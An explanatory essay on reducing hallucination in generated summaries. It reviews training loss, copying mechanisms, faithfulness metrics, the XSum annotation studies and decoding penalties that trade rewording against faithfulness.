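# Reducing Hallucination in Generated Text Without Losing Fluency or Information

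## Unsupported text, rewording and how models write

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to summarize documents, translate, hold conversations and answer questions. The output is nearly always grammatical and plausible, but some of it contains statements that the source document doesn't support or, where there is no source, statements that are false or made up. Researchers call this hallucination. It is easy to eliminate if nothing else matters. A summarizer that copies the first sentence of every article makes nothing up, and neither does a chatbot that replies "I don't know" to every question. It is harder to reduce hallucination in text that still rewords, informs and reads well.

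### One token at a time

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the source and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure can then take the most likely token, draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, or extend several candidate texts in parallel and choose the most likely text.

The probabilities come from training. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes the usual method for summarization. The model receives an article and a human-written summary (the reference). At each position in the summary, the training program computes a loss, −log P(w\*), where w\* is the word the human used. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave that word a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred, and infinite if it gave zero. Training adjusts the model until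 the average loss is small.

Nothing in that formula depends on whether the article supports w\*. The article matters only so far as it helps predict the word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a text can be inconsistent with its source and still be quite probable under the model.

The problem gets worse when the references themselves contain unsupported additions. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) studied Gigaword, a collection of news texts with their headlines. In one pair, the text is about Microsoft unveiling a new operating system, and according to the headline the upgrade reaches businesses "Thursday", a day the text never mentions. To lower its loss on that pair, a model has to assign probability to a weekday that the text doesn't support, and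 it will then add weekdays to other headlines too. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 headlines by hand and found that 35 percent required a fact missing from the text. Maynez and colleagues found the same fault in the references for one-sentence news summaries. Such headlines also affect training more than their number suggests. Their average loss was 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text, and because the loss has no upper limit, training cannot ignore them.

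One early remedy was to make copying easier. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, started from the observation that people repeat names and even long phrases in conversation, and built a network that could do likewise. The version by See and colleagues is simple to follow. Beside the probabilities over its vocabulary, their model computes a second set over the words of the article, and a switch between 0 and 1, p_gen, mixes the two:

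P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w)

The model mostly generates its own words when p_gen is near 1 and mostly copies words from the article when it is near 0. Copying helped with an article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency. A model that couldn't copy replaced the rare word "thwart" with "destabilize", and so wrote that Buhari's administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". The copying model kept "thwart criminals". However, the final system copied whole article sentences 35 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for the human references.

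Copying doesn't guarantee support either if the copied pieces are short enough to recombine. In one of the copying model's summaries, which See and colleagues presented as accurate, Buhari plans to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". Both halves of that phrase are in the article, but there Buhari wants to curb violence in the northeast, and the corruption is nationwide.

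### One article, five summaries

Here is an invented article: "A ferry with 212 passengers ran aground off Oban on Monday night. Lifeboats took everyone ashore by dawn, and two people went to hospital with minor injuries. The operator has cancelled sailings until Thursday while engineers inspect the hull." Assuming all of it is accurate, we can compare five summaries.

| Summary | Kind | Supported by the article? | True? |
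| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ferry with 212 passengers ran aground off Oban on Monday night. | Copied | Yes | Yes |
| Lifeboats rescued more than 200 people from a stranded ferry near Oban; two were slightly hurt. | Correctly reworded | Yes | Yes |
| More than 200 people went to hospital after a ferry ran aground off Oban. | Distorted | No | No |
| A ferry ran aground off Oban, a port on the west coast of Scotland. | True but unsupported | Only in part | Yes |
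| There was an incident involving a ferry. | Safe but empty | Yes | Yes |

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the world, though some papers use "factuality" or "factual consistency" to mean faithfulness. The sentence about Scotland shows the difference, since it is true but goes beyond the article. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example: if a passage says that water smells, a summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful.

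The hospital summary is an intrinsic hallucination, which misuses material from the source. The article mentions both the people and the hospital, but the summary connects them wrongly. The Scottish port is an extrinsic hallucination, which adds something a reader cannot infer from the source. Such an addition may be true, like this one, or invented, as it would be if the summary had said the ferry was in thick fog.

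An extractive summary uses the source's wording, and an abstractive one uses new words; most real summaries mix the two. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call abstractive summaries more error-prone, because paraphrasing can change the meaning. Informativeness is how much of the information the reader needs is in the text, and the "incident" summary has almost none. Fluency is how natural a text sounds to someone who has not seen the source. All five summaries are fluent, including the false one, so fluency does not show whether a summary is accurate.

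A system can therefore avoid error by copying instead of rewording, by leaving out detail, or by declining to answer. Declining is right when the source lacks the answer, as when a system is asked why the ferry ran aground and replies that the article gives no cause. But if it says it doesn't know how many people went to hospital, it makes no false statement yet withholds the number, which the article gives as two. Scoring rules can make such caution look better than it is. The annotation guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, count a wrong answer given with hesitation as an error but not as a hallucination. Under that rule, a model could lower its hallucination count by sounding less sure, without getting more answers right.

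So a lower error rate alone shows little. The more useful question is whether the share of unsupported content can still fall when the amount of rewording, the amount of detail and the fluency are held fixed.

### How to judge support

Human annotators are the usual standard for judging whether a source supports a sentence. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) ask annotators first whether the sentence is understandable in context, and then whether a typical listener would agree that "according to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence with its pronouns and omissions filled in. For example, annotators read "He was 25 years old" as a statement about a named person at a given date. Even with careful instructions, people disagree. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*,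 Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured agreement among three annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.79 on whether a summary covered a given fact, but only 0.58 on whether a sentence was faithful.

Entailment models are the oldest automatic substitutes for human judgment still in wide use. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Maynez and colleagues trained one on pairs of single sentences, then applied it to whole articles and their summaries. Despite this mismatch, its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for word overlap with the reference summary.

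In the question-answering method, one program writes questions that the summary answers, another answers them from the source, and matching answers count as support. In the same experiment, this method's correlation with human judgment was 0.04. One summary said a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine", and annotators marked part of this as hallucinated. The first program wrote a question asking what type of mine had collapsed, which assumed the doubtful claim that a mine had collapsed. The second found "coal" in the article, so the method counted the answer as supported.

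More recent evaluations often use a large language model as the judge, which may split the text into separate claims and check each against the source. The accuracy of these judges depends heavily on the material. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which existing detectors disagreed, and the best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58 percent, where guessing gives 50. Some months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84 percent on the same test set, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Even at that level, a judge makes enough errors to hide a small difference between two systems.

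A summary that copies the article's first sentence scores perfectly on nearly all of these checks. The annotator finds the sentence in the article, the whole article entails it, questions about it have the same answers in both places, and every claim in it checks out. A human might still object if the sentence opened with an unexplained "he". Such cases reveal little in a test, and Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, removed statements that closely matched the document because checking them was trivial.

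Maynez and colleagues suggest pairing entailment with a score against a human reference, but for news that score is a weak check on copying. On a large collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best model of See and colleagues scored 39.5 on word overlap with the references, while the first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, scored 40.3. Evaluation also needs separate measures of rewording, to detect copying, and of content, to detect empty summaries. Min and colleagues measure content by listing the key facts of each document and scoring how many the summary covers.

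### What counts as supported

Maynez and colleagues do not count a paraphrase as a hallucination, nor anything that a reader can infer from the document. This rule can be hard to apply. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text with George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. Most people would accept "Harrison was 25 when the album came out" as supported, though it takes a subtraction. The other example is harder to judge. A text lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the model writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the theatrical versions.

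Seo and colleagues drew 1,749 items from 14 test sets for fact-checking programs and found that 9.1 percent were ambiguous and another 6.7 percent were mislabeled. Some ambiguous items depended on outside knowledge, such as that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club, and others on rounding, such as whether 1000.3 supports "1000". After they corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous items, a specialized checker called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine systems.

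Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, try to define the boundary between supported and unsupported text by logical implication. A sentence is supported if the document alone implies it, contradicting if the document implies its negation, "Out-Dependent" if it follows only from the document together with outside knowledge, and fabricated if it does not follow even then. Support is explicit if each event, relation or state in the sentence has an equivalent in the document, and implicit otherwise. In their example of an Out-Dependent sentence, a golf article says that Jack Nicklaus put on a green jacket, and a model writes that he won the Masters Tournament, which is correct, but only golf followers can tell. Knowledge of what words mean counts as part of the document, so replacing "ferry" with the broader term "vessel" in the Oban story would be supported, while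 calling Oban "a port on the west coast of Scotland" would be Out-Dependent. Of the 2,044 summary sentences they labelled, 74 percent were supported, about 15 percent were contradicting or fabricated, and 9 percent were Out-Dependent. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as hallucinations would therefore raise the hallucination rate from about 15 to about 24 percent.

The choice of what to count as a hallucination can also change how systems rank. Bao and colleagues labelled a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge or common sense supported it and a reader would accept it. On their deliberately hard examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too.

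Researchers also disagree about what generated text should be consistent with. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose defining hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treating factuality separately. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. A model does hallucinate if it reads a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris". They also redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so an unsupported addition to a summary, which is extrinsic in the older usage, can now be intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the new sense, and both senses are now in use. For text with a source, the older usage is more practical because anyone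 who has the source can apply it. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory can search a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it includes Wikipedia.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that every evaluation state the reference world that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that a fictional character has no real address. Whether that is a hallucination depends on whether the passage or the real world has priority, so the evaluator can settle the question by stating which does. More contestably, Liu, Gangal and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, not claims whose truth is unknown. In one of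 their examples, a model invents a population of two million for Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, and they mark that claim "unknown". It is an extrinsic hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definition, because nothing in the retrieved document supports it.

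## The 2020 study of one-sentence news summaries

A BBC news article usually opens with a sentence that sums up the story. To build XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, researchers removed each article's first sentence and used it as the reference summary and the rest as the article, as Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) explain in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. This made a large collection easy to build. However, an opening sentence often gives full names, job titles, places and dates that the journalist doesn't repeat, so the shortened article may lack facts that its reference summary contains.

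Maynez and colleagues chose XSum because a summarizer can't do well on it by copying sentences, and because annotators can check a single sentence closely. For each of 500 articles, they collected the reference summary and one summary from each of four systems. PTGEN was See and colleagues' model, which can switch between generating words and copying them. TConvS2S was a convolutional network that also received information about the article's topics. TranS2S was a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on XSum from scratch. BERTS2S had the same design but started from the weights of BERT, a network Google had trained on a large body of text.

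Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article, marked every unsupported passage, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated system summaries were nevertheless true.

| Summary written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but true |
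| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalists (references) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

All the figures are shares of the 500 summaries, and some summaries contained both kinds of error. Between 73 and 79 percent of the system summaries contained hallucination, as did 76.9 percent of the references, which were sentences written by the articles' journalists. Those references counted as hallucinated because the rest of the article didn't support them. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were true and left them out of the second round.

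### Learning to add things

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, re-examined the same 500 references for what the journalists had added. They found unsupported names in 36 percent and unsupported numbers or quantities in 18 percent.

A model trained on such pairs learns to supply names and dates whether or not it can know the right ones, just as a model trained on Kang and Hashimoto's headlines learns to supply weekdays. One XSum summary correctly added the detail "Cardiff", but in another a model wrongly named a café "Waverley".

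Both examples come from Cao, Dong and Cheung's *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). To investigate where the correct details came from, they trained two models to fill in a missing name in a summary, one on XSum and one on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Many of the true additions were probable only under the XSum model. For the additions with the largest gap between the two models' probabilities, Cao and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar training articles from each collection. The added name appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summarizer had apparently learned many of its correct additions from other BBC stories.

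The clearest evidence that reference summaries cause hallucination comes from an experiment that involved no further training. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Annotators gave its one-sentence summaries of XSum articles an average faithfulness rating of 0.97 out of 1 when the prompt contained no examples, but 0.77 when it included five XSum articles with their reference summaries. The same procedure with CNN and Daily Mail examples changed the rating only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the fall was not a general effect of putting examples in the prompt. With the XSum examples, coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5.

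Bad references don't explain all of the systems' hallucinations, though. The systems distorted material from the article in 17 to 20 percent of their summaries, while the journalists did so in only 7.4 percent. Even some of the journalists' distortions may be mild, such as writing "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president separately. Maynez and colleagues attribute the systems' higher rate to a poor grasp of the document as a whole.

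### Copying compared with pretraining

PTGEN, which could copy words from the article, had only a small advantage in avoiding added material. Its rate of extrinsic hallucination was the lowest, at 63.3 percent, but BERTS2S, which had no copying switch, was at 64.1 percent. PTGEN also had the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination. When one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, PTGEN wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor.

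The data are too weak to show that copying exchanges one kind of error for the other, since Maynez and colleagues reported no significant difference between PTGEN and BERTS2S on either kind. The comparison does show that the ability to copy did not eliminate hallucination. PTGEN learned when to copy by training on the same references as the other systems, and by Goyal and colleagues' count, 36 percent of the words in XSum references don't occur in the article, compared with 17 percent for CNN. A model trained on such references is unlikely to learn to stay close to its source.

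The passages that annotators marked in PTGEN's output were also longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1 for BERTS2S. A count of summaries with at least one error does not reflect this difference in length. By number of words marked as extrinsic, PTGEN was clearly worse, with 12,075 against 9,302 across the three annotators.

Pretraining helped more. TranS2S and BERTS2S shared a design but started from different weights, and 20.7 percent of TranS2S summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9 percent of BERTS2S summaries. Pretraining did not reduce fluency. Annotators found incoherent wording in 9.5 percent of BERTS2S summaries, 11.5 percent of TranS2S summaries, and 20.3 percent of PTGEN summaries. But Maynez and colleagues describe BERTS2S as the most conservative of the four systems, and they didn't measure how much each system copied. Some of its advantage may therefore come from staying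 closer to the article's wording. Later experiments address this more directly by changing only how a single XSum model decodes.

### Additions that happen to be true

Maynez and colleagues would accept true information that isn't in the article if it makes the summary better. They point out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience may need background that the article doesn't explain.

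The study's own results give this position little support. Over 90 percent of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were false. About 3 percent of these summaries were true for PTGEN, the worst system, and about 10 percent for BERTS2S, the best. But the study counted a summary as true only if everything in it was true. A fifth system, which the annotators did not assess, correctly added "2016" to its sentence about the London election but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". That summary would count as false despite the correct date. The 90 percent figure therefore applies to whole summaries, and the share of added details that are false could be much lower.

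Cao and colleagues counted the additions individually. They took 800 summaries written by BART, a newer pretrained model also trained on XSum, and labelled each of the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in them. The article supported 68 percent of these. Another 441 (15.5 percent) were unsupported but true, and 421 (14.8 percent) were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The remaining 2 percent were intrinsic errors. So about half of the added details were correct. For instance, one summary expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps readers who don't follow European politics. The better result may be due to the better model or to the finer unit of counting, and we can't separate the two effects using these two studies.

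The main objection to accepting true additions is that a reader can't tell them from false ones. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) agree that such additions can be informative, but report that most of the literature treats them with caution because they can't be verified from the source. "Cardiff" and "Waverley" look equally credible, and if half of the added details are wrong, a reader who trusts them all will often believe something false.

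Readers often miss errors even when they have the source in front of them. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a small study in which people answered deliberately tricky questions about medical notes. In one part, they used GPT-4 summaries containing real hallucinations, which either contradicted the note or went beyond it. Readers answered 12.5 percent of these questions correctly with an ordinary summary, and 70 percent when phrases in the summary linked to the matching passages in the note. They were about equally confident in both conditions, so the readers without links seem not to have noticed how often they were wrong. With summaries that medical experts had checked, readers without links answered 75 percent of similar questions correctly.

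Cao and colleagues built a classifier to separate true names from false ones. It checks whether a name appears in the article and compares how probable the name is with and without the article, on the theory that the article makes a false name hardly any more likely. The classifier was 91 percent accurate, compared with 81 percent for the appearance check alone. But most names are supported by the article and therefore easy to classify. When the classifier had to sort names into supported, added but true, and added but false, it missed 44 percent of the false additions.

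The classifier was still good enough to improve a summarizer. Cao and colleagues used it to penalize false names during training. At the stronger of two settings, the share of names missing from the article fell from 42.0 to 32.8 percent, and the score from a separate faithfulness checker rose from 34.6 to 40.8. The summaries reworded the article about as much as before, with the share of two-word sequences that don't occur in the article falling only from 74.5 to 74.1 percent.

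Treating every addition as an error can make summaries less accurate. Chen and colleagues replaced unsupported names and numbers in BART's summaries with ones of the same type from the article, using a trained model to choose among the candidates. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, extrinsic hallucination fell from 72 to 9 percent, but intrinsic hallucination rose from 2 to 29 percent. One original summary correctly said that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl died at 87. Because the article didn't give his age, the program changed it to 39, a number that appeared in the article.

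The right amount of background also depends on the task. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of its five collections, SciNews, pairs research papers with accounts for the general public. When automatic checkers could consult only the paper, the human accounts scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. When the checkers could also search the web, the human accounts scored higher than the models, which suggests that much of what the writers added was correct background. Readers of popular science want that background, and a check against the paper alone penalizes writers for providing it. For a summary that people will use in place of the document, it is safer to allow only what the document supports, unless someone checks the additions.

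### Choosing the best-supported candidate

Maynez and colleagues also tried to get more faithful summaries from their existing systems by selecting, for each article, the one of the four system summaries with the highest entailment score. Of the selected summaries, 31.5 percent were faithful, compared with 26.9 percent for BERTS2S alone and about 23 percent for a random choice among the four. Other researchers have since used entailment scores as a reward during training.

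The selected summaries scored lower than BERTS2S (35.9 versus 38.4) on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of how many single words a summary shares with the reference. A drop like this usually suggests that the summaries lost some of the content the journalist thought important, but because XSum's references contain hallucinations themselves, it could also mean that the summaries had fewer hallucinations.

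Suppose the reference for our ferry story is "The ferry Marlin ran aground off Oban on Monday", and the article never names the ferry. A summary that omits "Marlin" but otherwise matches the reference scores 94 out of 100. One that guesses the name correctly scores 100, and one that guesses wrongly scores 89. Guessing therefore raises the average score if about half the guesses are right, and a false name lowers the score no more than any other mismatched word. PTGEN's sentence about the invented Nigel Goldsmith scored 45.7, well above the system's average of 30.

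ROUGE-1 fell partly because the selection often replaced a BERTS2S summary with one from a weaker system. The other three systems averaged only 30 to 32. When Maynez and colleagues trained the entailment model further on their annotators' judgments, slightly more of the selected summaries were faithful (31.7 percent) and ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.3, so more than half of the original loss was avoidable. However, they didn't report how much the selected summaries copied from the source. Entailment models score copied text higher, so the gain in faithfulness may have come partly from less rewording.

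Later work with large language models made XSum's references look even worse. Zhang and colleagues' annotators gave them an average faithfulness rating of 0.37, below every system tested except the smallest version of GPT-3. Systems with higher ROUGE-L scores (a variant that rewards matching word order) tended to be slightly less faithful. Goyal and colleagues found a similar conflict between ROUGE and readers' preferences. On XSum, GPT-3 scored 28.8 on ROUGE-1, while BRIO, a leading model trained on XSum, scored 49.7. But readers comparing summaries of 100 new BBC articles picked GPT-3's as the best for 57 percent of the articles and BRIO's for 20 percent. GPT-3's summaries were also longer and reused more of the article's wording, so the comparison did not test faithfulness alone.

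Poor references also occur outside news. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports that the human references in its collections scored lower than the weakest small model tested, often because they left out key information. But reference quality varies by collection, and Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found human references more faithful and more informative than the output of current models.

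Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of better references by hiring freelance writers to summarize 100 articles, half of them from XSum with the missing first sentence restored. When they scored the XSum systems against these new summaries, ROUGE-L agreed much better with the faithfulness ratings. The freelancers' summaries had a faithfulness rating of 0.93, close to Instruct Davinci's 0.98, although the freelancers reworded far more. Word coverage (the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article) was 0.81 for the freelancers, compared with 0.92 for the model. Fragment density, which measures how long the copied passages are, was 2.1 for the freelancers and 12.1 for the model.

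## Making one summarizer copy more or less

Summaries that depart further from their source's wording tend to be less faithful. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found this pattern in the output of five summarizers trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, on XSum, or on both. They discarded sentences copied straight from the article and asked annotators whether the rest were faithful. An average of 70 percent of annotators called sentences from See and colleagues' copying model faithful when it was trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only 40 percent did when it was trained on XSum. For BertSum, a summarizer built on BERT, the figure fell from 95 to 61 percent. The XSum versions of both models reworded almost everything, and about 97 percent of the three-word sequences in their sentences did not appear in the article.

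Annotators also agreed less about the reworded sentences. On average, 95 percent of them sided with the majority when judging BertSum's CNN and Daily Mail output, but only 70 percent did for its XSum output. Part of that drop occurs because 95 percent of the votes on the CNN and Daily Mail output were "faithful", which left little room for disagreement. But 70 percent is barely above the 69 percent expected if five people judged each sentence by tossing coins.

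These comparisons don't establish that rewording causes errors, because the XSum models had also learned from references full of unsupported details. Among the models trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, BertSum reworded more than the copying model (39 percent of its three-word sequences were new, compared with 13 percent) yet was far more faithful. A better test is to make a single trained model copy more or less and see how its errors change, as Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) did in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*.

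### Measuring how much a summary copies

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) introduced word coverage and fragment density in *Newsroom*. Their program reads the summary from left to right and, at each point, marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. These runs are the copied fragments.

word coverage = sum of fragment lengths / summary length

fragment density = sum of squared fragment lengths / summary length

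Because of the squares, fragment density is much higher for one long quotation than for the same number of scattered words.

The false summary of our ferry story, "More than 200 people went to hospital after a ferry ran aground off Oban", has 14 words and three copied fragments: "people went to hospital", "a ferry" and "ran aground off Oban". Its word coverage is 10/14, or 0.71, and its fragment density is (16 + 4 + 16)/14, or 2.6.

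Dreyer and colleagues combined five shares into a single score between 0 and 100 percent, called MINT. The first four are the fractions of the summary's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that occur in the article. The fifth is the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the summary's length. It detects copied sentences with a few synonyms swapped in, because the synonyms break up the four-word sequences but leave most words in order. MINT is 1 minus the harmonic mean of the five shares, so a higher score means more rewording. For the false ferry summary, the shares are 10/14, 7/13, 4/12, 2/11 and 6/14. Their harmonic mean is 0.35, so MINT is 65 percent (leaving out a smoothing step for the counts).

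| Summary | Word coverage | Fragment density | MINT, unsmoothed | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ferry with 212 passengers ran aground off Oban on Monday night. | 1.00 | 12.0 | 0% | Yes |
| More than 200 people went to hospital after a ferry ran aground off Oban. | 0.71 | 2.6 | 65% | No |
| Lifeboats rescued more than 200 people from a stranded ferry near Oban; two were slightly hurt. | 0.38 | 0.4 | 100% | Yes |

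The false summary falls between the two true ones on all three measures, which describe only wording.

### A penalty on long copies

Dreyer and colleagues used BART models that had already learned to summarize, and changed only the decoding. As the decoder compares candidate summaries, it multiplies the probability of each one by a discount for every copied fragment:

discount = 2^(−length²/h²)

The setting h is the fragment length at which the discount equals 0.5. With h = 4, the discount is about 0.84 for a two-word fragment, 0.5 for four words and 0.06 for eight. Two separate four-word fragments together get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so they are penalized much less than one eight-word fragment. Lowering h to 2 strengthens the penalty, so a four-word fragment gets 0.06. To make a model copy more, the decoder divides by the discount instead of multiplying by it.

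The penalty does not depend on meaning. A model steered away from "ran aground off Oban" could avoid the penalty equally well by writing "got stuck near Oban" or "sank near Oban". The experiment therefore measures the effect of pushing a model away from its most likely wording, which may do more harm than rewording by a model that has learned to do it well.

Dreyer and colleagues tested four models, one trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, one on XSum, and two on Multi-News, which pairs groups of articles about the same event with a professional editor's summary. They ran the models under 17 settings in all and collected human judgments on 600 summaries per setting. For each summary, three crowdworkers judged one randomly chosen sentence against the nine most similar sentences from the source. Only about 15 percent of applicants had passed the entry test for this work. Professional news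 editors also judged whole summaries against whole articles for seven sets of summaries, and their faithfulness rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the crowdworkers' rates.

Judging single sentences may also avoid a weakness of whole-summary labels, which is that annotators seem to accept a summary when most of it is right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged the same sentence or sentences. They checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. However, faithfulness rates look better for sentences than they would for whole summaries. If 91 percent of sentences are faithful and errors are independent, only about three-quarters of three-sentence summaries have no error.

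### What happened to faithfulness

Each cell below gives MINT first and then the share of judged sentences that were faithful, both in percent.

| Training data | Copying rewarded, h = 2 | No constraint | Copying penalized, h = 4 | Copying penalized, h = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 9.7 / 94.8 | 17.6 / 91.2 | 43.5 / 87.0 | 70.8 / 76.7 |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 26.8 / 82.2 | 37.0 / 73.5 | 56.1 / 68.5 | 76.2 / 53.5 |
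| Multi-News, first 500 words | 33.6 / 73.5 | 45.9 / 66.5 | 62.3 / 59.7 | 79.7 / 46.5 |
| XSum | 74.5 / 51.7 | 80.8 / 45.3 | 84.0 / 43.7 | 88.3 / 40.7 |

Faithfulness fell in every row as rewording increased. For the CNN and Daily Mail model, raising MINT from 17.6 to 70.8 lowered faithfulness from 91.2 to 76.7 percent. The milder penalty accounted for only 4.2 points of that drop, though it more than doubled MINT. With 600 judgments per setting, chance alone can move a figure by two to four points, so the small steps in the XSum row could each be due to chance.

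The XSum model was still often unfaithful when it copied more. An even stronger reward for copying (h = 1) lowered its MINT to 55.8, but faithfulness rose only from 45.3 to 53.7 percent. Both percentages may be too high, because Dreyer and colleagues put the missing first sentence back into each article before the crowdworkers judged the summaries. A name or date that the model guessed correctly could then count as supported.

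To compare models at the same amount of rewording, Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line through each model's results and used it to estimate faithfulness at a MINT of 50 percent. The estimate was 84.4 percent for the CNN and Daily Mail model and 56.7 percent for the XSum model. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, since that model's MINT never went below 55.8 percent. The measured results show a similar gap. The CNN and Daily Mail model was 76.7 percent faithful at a MINT of 70.8 percent, and the XSum model was 51.7 percent faithful at a MINT of 74.5 percent.

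Systems trained on the same data also differed in faithfulness at similar levels of copying. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, BART and an older system called BottomUp had MINT scores of 16.8 and 17.2, but 91.2 percent of BART's judged sentences were faithful, compared with 67.3 percent of BottomUp's. So the amount of copying explains some of a system's errors but leaves a large part unexplained.

*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) pushes a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, toward copying. The decoder adds a fixed bonus to any word that would continue a two-word sequence from the article, which multiplies the word's odds against unboosted words by about 20. Annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and found the boosted summary more faithful in nine, less faithful in four and equally faithful in 37. They saw no difference in readability, and informativeness was split almost evenly. Iyer and Caragea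 call the faithfulness gain significant, but a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The drop in rewording was clearer. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the model produced 4 percent of the reference summaries' new words without the bonus and 2 percent with it.

### Why the models differ

The two Multi-News models help explain why faithfulness differs at the same level of copying. Both started from the same BART weights and trained on the same editors' summaries, but one received the first 800 words of each group of articles and the other received only the first 500. The editors had written from the full articles, so the shorter input supported less of each summary.

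A model trained on such pairs should learn to add details, as the XSum models did. The results fit this explanation, since at a MINT of 50 percent, the 800-word model was 68.9 percent faithful and the 500-word model was 64.4 percent faithful.

This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of XSum with CNN and Daily Mail, which differ in many ways. But the 500-word model was also given less text when it wrote its test summaries. Having less material to fill a summary might lead a model to invent more, even if it had trained on perfect references. Training the models on different input lengths and testing them on the same input would separate the two effects.

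### Combining faithfulness and rewording in one score

Dreyer and colleagues argue that researchers should consider how much each system rewords when comparing faithfulness rates. They liken a system that rewords little to a search engine, which can achieve high precision by returning very few results. Their adjusted score is (2F + A)/3, where F is faithfulness and A is MINT, a measure of rewording.

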